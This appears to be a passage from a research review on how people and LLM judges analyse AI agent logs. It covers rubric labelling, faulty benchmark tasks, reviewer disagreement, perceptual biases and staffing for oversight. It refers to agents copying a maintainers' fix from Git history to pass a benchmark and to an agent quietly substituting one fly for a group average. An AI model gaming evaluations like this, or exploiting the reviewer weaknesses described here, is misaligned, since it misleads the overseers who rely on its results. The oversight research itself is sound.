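Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, propose much the same practice for labelling logs as Dubois and colleagues do. The two papers share four authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

Researchers first state what they want to find out, because this determines which errors matter most. If they are looking for agents that deleted a database, they can easily check a few false alarms by hand, so the search should miss as little as possible. If they want to know how much a behaviour changes an agent's chance of success, both misses and false alarms can distort the answer. They also need to check that the log contains what a reviewer needs, such as the full instructions given to the agent.

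The researchers then write a rubric, starting with a broad question and narrowing it as they read transcripts and find confusing cases. "Did the agent cheat?" might become a set of conditions: the history contained a repair made after the bug report, the agent displayed it, the agent's edit reproduced it, and the instructions didn't allow this. Finally, people label a balanced set of cases that weren't used to write the rubric, and the researchers compare these labels with the LLM judge's.

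A balanced set makes good use of the reviewers' time but can make precision look too high. Suppose a judge catches 95% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions. Its precision is 95% on a set that is half misbehaviour, but only 16% on a log where 1% of actions are misbehaviour.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the practice with a scanner that detects refusals. On 400 samples, it achieved an F1 score of 0.998 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) and chose the right one of four labels 99.0% of the time. One researcher had labelled the samples, which seems acceptable because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. But the team changed the rubric after reviewing the results and tested the new version on the same validation set. That set was no longer held out, so a fair test would need new cases.

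### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that some tasks were faulty, so they looked for tasks that agents almost never completed and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often.

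Under their rubric, a task is faulty only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably did what the customer asked, and still failed because of a problem such as an incorrect answer key. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

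The researchers measured the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of five attempts. When they removed the tasks they had judged faulty, the average over 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This rise doesn't confirm that the tasks were faulty, because the researchers had looked for faults partly among the tasks that agents failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whatever the reason for the failures. The individual faults are better evidence. In one task, for example, anyone can check that the date of birth in the answer key differs from the one the agent's tool returned.

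After finishing this analysis, the researchers learned that a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark. They compared all four sets of verdicts, and their counts also give the kappas:

| Reviews compared | Same verdict, out of 50 tasks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and Amazon | 41 | 0.64 |
| Researchers and GPT-5 | 36 | 0.44 |
| Researchers and Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Amazon and GPT-5 | 35 | 0.41 |
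| Amazon and Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 0.54 |

Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each human review about as well as the two human reviews agreed with each other. The researchers treat their own labels as ground truth, which gives Sonnet 4.5 a recall of 96% and a precision of 73%, with nine false alarms. But Amazon's team had also called four of those nine tasks faulty, so it is unclear whether the judge was wrong about them. The researchers ran the judges before checking the tasks by hand, so the judges' verdicts may have influenced their own. The comparison with Amazon avoids this problem, since neither team seems to have used the other's verdicts.

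Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that every evaluation must itself be evaluated, without end. They reply that log analysis provides useful information at a reasonable cost even when it is imperfect. This is a good reason to analyse logs, but it doesn't show where the checking can stop. In practice it can stop at facts that need hardly any judgement, like the two dates of birth. When instructions are ambiguous, there is no such fact, and reviewers may continue to disagree.

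### Recording disagreement

Researchers often need one label per action, and a majority vote is an easy way to get it, but it can discard the only informed verdict. Suppose five people review a `git show` command, and only one of them knows that the Git history contains the answer. She calls the command copying, the other four call it routine, and the final label is "acceptable".

A better record would keep the following for each reviewer:

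- the verdict, with "cannot tell from this log" as an option
- the reviewer's confidence and reasons
- what the reviewer had seen, such as the whole run, the task's instructions or the display's colours
- separate answers about what the agent did and whether the task allowed it

Separate answers help to resolve disputes. If reviewers disagree about whether the agent displayed a later change, they can check the log. If they disagree about whether it was allowed to, they can ask the benchmark's maintainers. Dubois and colleagues also mention the Delphi method, in which reviewers typically see each other's reasons anonymously and can revise their verdicts over several rounds. In the `git show` example, the four other reviewers would learn the fact they lacked. Researchers should also keep the original verdicts, because people may change theirs just to fit in with the group.

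Some cases will stay uncertain, and Solomon and colleagues allow for this when they label an agent's answers as hallucinated or sound. One of their measures is how similar an answer is in meaning to the correct answer. An answer must score below 0.6 to count as hallucinated, while a score above 0.7 is enough to count as sound, which leaves a narrow band for uncertain cases. Dropping these cases from a test will probably make the detector look better than it is, because they are the hardest. Researchers should report how many there were and how the detector handled them.

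Another option is to report a range when the labels are disputed. The researchers and Amazon's team agreed that 20 of the τ-Bench tasks (40%) were faulty, and at least one of the teams considered 29 (58%) faulty. "Between 40% and 58%" describes this evidence better than "50%". If a conclusion holds at both ends of the range, the disputed labels don't affect it.

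## Experiments on how people misjudge displays and rare events

Someone who reads a random sample to estimate what an analyst missed can also miss things. Psychologists and visualisation researchers have measured several relevant mistakes in controlled experiments. Few of these experiments used agent logs, so how well each result transfers depends on how closely the task resembles reading them.

### Seeing patterns in noise

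*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people report patterns that aren't there. The study used artificial data, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the findings that participants reported were false.

Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes an experiment with 28 students who had taken introductory statistics and had used data-analysis tools before. Each student spent up to 15 minutes using bar charts, heat maps and filters to explore 300 or 1,000 records about online shoppers or people's sleep. The program that generated the data paired the attributes at random and correlated only the attributes within each pair. The researchers asked for "any reliable observations", and the students reported 155.

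Nearly all the mistakes were false reports of a pattern. When students reported a pattern, they were wrong 74% of the time on average, but when they reported no pattern, they were wrong only 2% of the time.

Zgraggen explains this with dice. The chance of rolling two sixes is 1 in 36, but someone who rolls 100 times has a 94% chance of getting them at least once. Looking at another chart is like rolling again, because with enough charts, noise will eventually produce something striking. The researchers used session recordings and eye-tracking data to count 620 comparisons that the students made without reporting a finding. The students made about four of these comparisons for each finding they reported.

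The researchers then turned the findings into statistical tests and compared three ways of running them:

| Check on the findings | False discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Test on the same data, counting only the reported findings | 11% |
| Test on the same data, counting every comparison | about 5% |
| Test on new data | about 5% |

Testing a finding on the same data that suggested it removes most of the errors, but the error rate is still about twice the 5% that the procedure is supposed to allow. Counting every comparison the analyst made solves this without new data, but a program would have to work out what the analyst was comparing. In a preliminary attempt, a simple classifier identified the type of finding from the students' spoken comments 68% of the time.

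Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and Insights* that nobody can call a 60% rate of false findings excessive without knowing how much harm a false finding does. The students lost nothing by guessing, and their charts didn't show uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues therefore paid 180 people partly according to their decisions. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing profits for 20 of a region's 200 stores, and decided which regions were profitable overall. They gained 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so, to encourage them to keep false discoveries below 25%.

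Participants didn't manage it. The rate was 39% for those who saw averages with confidence intervals and 34% for those who saw a curve of the likely averages. A simple statistical rule that ignored the number of charts had a rate of about 45%, and people who saw only the raw points did worse than the rule. A standard correction for multiple comparisons had a rate between 5% and 17%. Participants also made false claims at about the same rate per chart whether they saw 12 charts or 20, although more charts call for more caution.

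Hodoscope's map most resembles the raw points, because its colours don't show uncertainty. An analyst who looks at 20 areas for each of 15 models makes 300 comparisons. If 5% of the areas look striking by chance, she will see about 15 that mean nothing.

But the analyst can read the actions in an area, which the students couldn't do with a dot on a chart. If she sees that a `git show` command printed the maintainers' repair and the agent used it, she knows the agent copied the repair, even if the area was red only by chance. False patterns mostly waste her time or lead to false claims about groups, such as "the newer model copies more often", so she needs a test for such claims.

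### Hiding the real map among shuffled ones

In a line-up test, researchers hide the real plot among plots of random data and ask people to pick the one that looks most different. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* that if the real data contain no pattern, an observer who hasn't seen the real plot has a 1 in *m* chance of picking it from *m* plots. With 20 plots, that is 5%.

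One observer's correct pick is only just significant at the usual threshold, so several observers provide better evidence. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) reports a line-up in which 11 of 73 observers chose the real plot, compared with about four expected by chance. The published p-value is 0.0171. It would have been about 0.001 if all the choices had been independent, and is presumably higher because everyone saw the same 20 plots and one of the random ones may happen to look dull or odd. The researchers removed titles, units and axis labels so that observers would judge only the shapes.

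A case from biology shows why this is useful for maps of high-dimensional data. Li and colleagues mention a published study in which researchers overinterpreted the separation between groups on a two-dimensional plot. Slides published by CUSO (2015), an association of Swiss universities, show the data as 48 wasps in four groups of 12, with 40 variables per wasp. The plotting method looked for the view that best separated the groups. With nearly as many variables as wasps, it can separate the groups even when the data are noise. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues applied visual tests to this problem in *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations*.

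Hodoscope's projection doesn't search for separation between groups, but analysts do when they look for the reddest area. They could test a red area as follows, using the invented log in which an older and a newer model each attempted the same 200 repairs:

1. For each repair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels of the two models' runs, so that the newer model's whole run counts as the older model's and vice versa.
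2. Draw the map again with the swapped labels and the same colour scale.
3. Repeat this until there are 19 shuffled maps, and put the real one in a random position among them.
4. Remove the names and summaries, and ask colleagues who haven't seen the real map which of the 20 is the most different.

Swapping whole runs matters because one run can repeat the same action many times. The log contains 70 `git show` actions, 55 of them from the newer model. If they came from 70 runs on different repairs, random swaps would give the newer model about 35 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 55 would be very unlikely. But if all 55 came from one run that got stuck and the other 15 from a single run of the older model, about half the shuffled maps would give the newer model at least 55, and the real map would rightly not stand out. Shuffling the labels of individual actions would split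 the stuck run between the models and make the real map wrongly stand out.

When the groups differ in size, the program should also redo the layout after each shuffle. Hodoscope copies the smaller groups' actions before it arranges the points, so the positions depend partly on the labels. If the program kept the old layout, a map with shuffled labels could look different from the original just because its points were arranged using the original labels.

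Line-ups need several people, and Li and colleagues advise against them when a conventional test is adequate. For example, a program can shuffle the labels 1,000 times, record the largest density difference on each shuffled map, and check how often it exceeds the largest difference on the real map. Using the largest difference accounts for all the places the analyst might have looked. *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general framework for testing visual patterns that people find during repeated exploration. Line-ups still have the advantage that observers can notice a pattern nobody thought to measure.

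Individual observers vary, so *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) recommends combining several people's choices for a more stable result. The "Rorschach" protocol of Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) takes less effort and needs only one analyst, who looks at plots of random data to learn how much structure chance can produce. Viewing ten shuffled maps would take a few minutes and might lead the analyst to give less weight to a faint red patch.

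Another remedy is to draw the uncertainty on the map. Hodoscope could, for example, fade any area whose colour changes when the program leaves out a few runs. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) compares uncertainty displays to confidence intervals, and line-ups to hypothesis tests. Sarma and colleagues' results suggest that showing uncertainty would reduce false discoveries without eliminating them. However, participants who saw the uncertainty also overlooked more of the profitable regions, and an analyst looking for serious misbehaviour may prefer following more false leads to missing real cases.

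These tests are unsuitable for deciding whether to read a red area. A single harmful run would fail them, because swapping the labels only moves that run to the other model.

### Missing what is rare

People also overlook targets more often when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered pictures, a task designed to resemble luggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They missed more in the last condition because they had got used to finding nothing, not because the targets were harder to see.

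Fleck and Mitroff (2007) later argued that many of these misses were hasty key presses, and showed that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the effect in experts too. They slipped mammograms with known results into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

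The effect should matter less for an analyst exploring a good map, because a large share of what she reads is misbehaviour once she opens the `git show` cluster. It should matter more for someone reading a random sample of unflagged actions, which analysts need to do to estimate recall. Perhaps one in a hundred of those actions is bad, the same prevalence as in the hardest condition of the 2005 experiment.

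The size of the effect may be quite different for logs than for pictures. Searching a picture takes seconds, and people can miss a target because they stop looking too soon. A two-line action leaves little to search, so a reviewer who misses an abnormal command is more likely to have read it and dismissed it. A long trajectory is more like a cluttered picture, and a reviewer may stop before reaching the abnormal step.

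One remedy is to plant known cases among the real ones. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made observers more willing to report a target, and that they stayed so while targets were rare. Several other attempts to make observers less conservative failed. A reviewer of agent logs could start each session with 20 practice actions, half of them bad, and see the correct answer immediately after judging each one.

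Planting cases throughout the sample takes more time but also measures the reviewer's performance. If a sample of 400 actions contains four real cases, adding 40 planted ones raises the prevalence from 1% to 10%. At 50 seconds per action, the planted cases add 33 minutes to more than five hours of reading. But the reviewer may get better at noticing the planted kinds of case while unfamiliar kinds stay as rare and as easy to miss as before.

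### What rarity does to a list of flags

Rare misbehaviour also makes most alarms false, even with a careful reviewer. Suppose a log has 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. The reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 495 |
| **Passed** | 20 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of her 575 flags are correct, so her precision is about 14%.

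For a share $\pi$ of bad actions, a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, precision depends much more on *f* than on *s*. If 1% of actions are bad, catching all of them instead of 80% would raise precision only from 14% to 17%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8% would raise it from 14% to about 50%.

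A second reviewer can achieve that more easily than the first can. If another person with the same error rates reads the 575 flagged actions and the team keeps only those that both flag, 64 true cases and about 25 false ones remain. Precision rises to 72%, but recall falls from 80% to 64%. This assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic for people with the same background.

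The second reviewer should not know which actions the first one flagged, because she may be inclined to agree with the flags. The team therefore needs to mix some unflagged actions into the set she reviews.

### Early impressions

An analyst's first impression can influence what she looks at next and how she judges it. Cho, Wesslen and colleagues tested this in *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics* (2017), using an interface that combined several views of the same data. They primed participants with different pieces of information before the analysis. The priming affected participants' decisions and, according to records of their clicks, which views they preferred and the path their analysis took.

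Zgraggen describes a participant whose session shows that this can happen without any priming. She wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better. She then spent the rest of the session looking for what might affect how quickly people fall asleep, such as stress and fitness, which she might not otherwise have examined. This is one anecdote, but it resembles what an analyst does after she first finds something in a log.

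The finding about paths probably also applies to displays of agent logs, which likewise have several views and no fixed path through them. A tutorial that uses the git exploit as its example could lead analysts to look for git clusters. The suggested reading order could also influence what analysts look for, since everyone who follows it starts with the same action.

Anchoring's effect on reviewers' verdicts is harder to predict. Anchoring experiments often ask for a number or a forecast, and people rely on the starting point because they don't know the answer. A reviewer can check the text of an agent's action, so anchoring is more likely to affect ambiguous cases, such as whether an agent read the history to understand the code or to find the answer.

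A blind second review helps guard against the influence of an analyst's starting point only if the second analyst starts somewhere else. The two analysts could start with different models, or one could start from the map and the other from a random sample of runs. If they reach the same conclusion, their starting points are less likely to explain it. Cho and colleagues didn't test either arrangement.

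### Deferring to flags and fluent explanations

Some displays mark actions that a program considers suspicious. People may then follow the program when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias by giving 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, and some were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

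An analyst of agent logs might resist a flag more easily than a radiologist can, because she can open the run and look for facts that show whether the flag is right. But she might also find it harder, because radiologists train for years on cases with known outcomes, and no one has comparable training in recognising new kinds of agent misbehaviour.

Flags from language models are often wrong. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on computer logs from 51 scenarios, some with simulated attacks and some without. The models did well at recognising stolen data, but in the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Odd names and large amounts of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms. An analyst searching for unusual behaviour is likely to find the same features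 suspicious, so she would probably struggle to correct these mistakes.

When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were fairly accurate. But they also explain their wrong flags, which could mislead analysts. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The web agent experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is consistent with this, as participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface. That small study is the closest to agent logs, but it covered wrong answers rather than misbehaviour.

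Fluent work can have the same effect without any explanation. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), describes a laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result was within the accepted range, and the researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded. They noticed the substitution only when they examined how the agent had reached the result.

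The obvious remedy is to hide the agent's justification until the analyst has made her own judgement, and some evidence suggests that this order helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a developer who chose displays by user ratings might remove them.

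In Hodoscope, the remedy could start with hiding the summaries' guesses at the agent's motive on the analyst's first reading. A guess such as "For understanding how the code evolved" makes a copied fix sound innocent before the analyst has read the command.

The display shouldn't hide the agent's reasoning permanently, because the reasoning can show that the agent had already found the fault before it looked at the history. The analyst could record one verdict before reading the reasoning and another after. If her verdict often changes from "misbehaviour" to "acceptable", someone should check those runs for independent evidence that supports the agent's account.

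### Time and authority to act

Most of these experiments tested people for about an hour or less, with nothing else to do. Security teams work under worse conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout. Anand and colleagues also link the volume of false alarms to slow responses and missed attacks. The burnout figure doesn't show how much accuracy people lose, and many causes of burnout may be unrelated to alerts. Still, someone who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

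Agent logs can produce that much work. Checking the 575 flags in the example above would take eight hours at 50 seconds each, and many would need longer because the reviewer has to read what happened before and after. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

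If the team limits the reviewer's workload, it has to choose which flags to leave unread. In two hours, she can check 144 of the 575 flags. A random 144 would include about 20 of the 80 true cases. Ranking the flags so that likely misbehaviour comes first would include more, but would also make her depend more on the program that ranks them. She may plausibly judge those 144 more accurately than the last 144 of a full day, but none of these studies measured this.

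Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more than low-stakes ones. They cite Anthropic, which runs a lightweight check on all of a model's traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flags. This cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%. The result is good evidence that filtering saves computing, but it doesn't show that filtering helps human reviewers make better decisions. Reviewers would also still need to sample the traffic that the first check passed.

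Passi and Singh argue that organisations often make people responsible for overseeing agents without giving them the means to do it. They say effective intervention depends on knowing what the system can do, having a usable view of what it did, and having control over it. A pause button is little help if the overseer can't tell when to press it. Without these conditions, overseers become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

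Their evidence comes mainly from observing one computational biology laboratory, along with interviews and earlier research. It can show how oversight fails in practice, but not how often it fails or how much any recommendation would help. The laboratory was also a favourable setting, because its experts had time to examine traces and evaluating agents was their job. An employee who reviews agent runs between other duties would probably notice less.

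Passi and Singh want organisations to give overseers dedicated time and training, and to specify who can stop an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records or demand a rerun. A rerun made the finding on Commit0 convincing. An analyst who can't get one has to rely on her reading of the log and may never find out if it is wrong.
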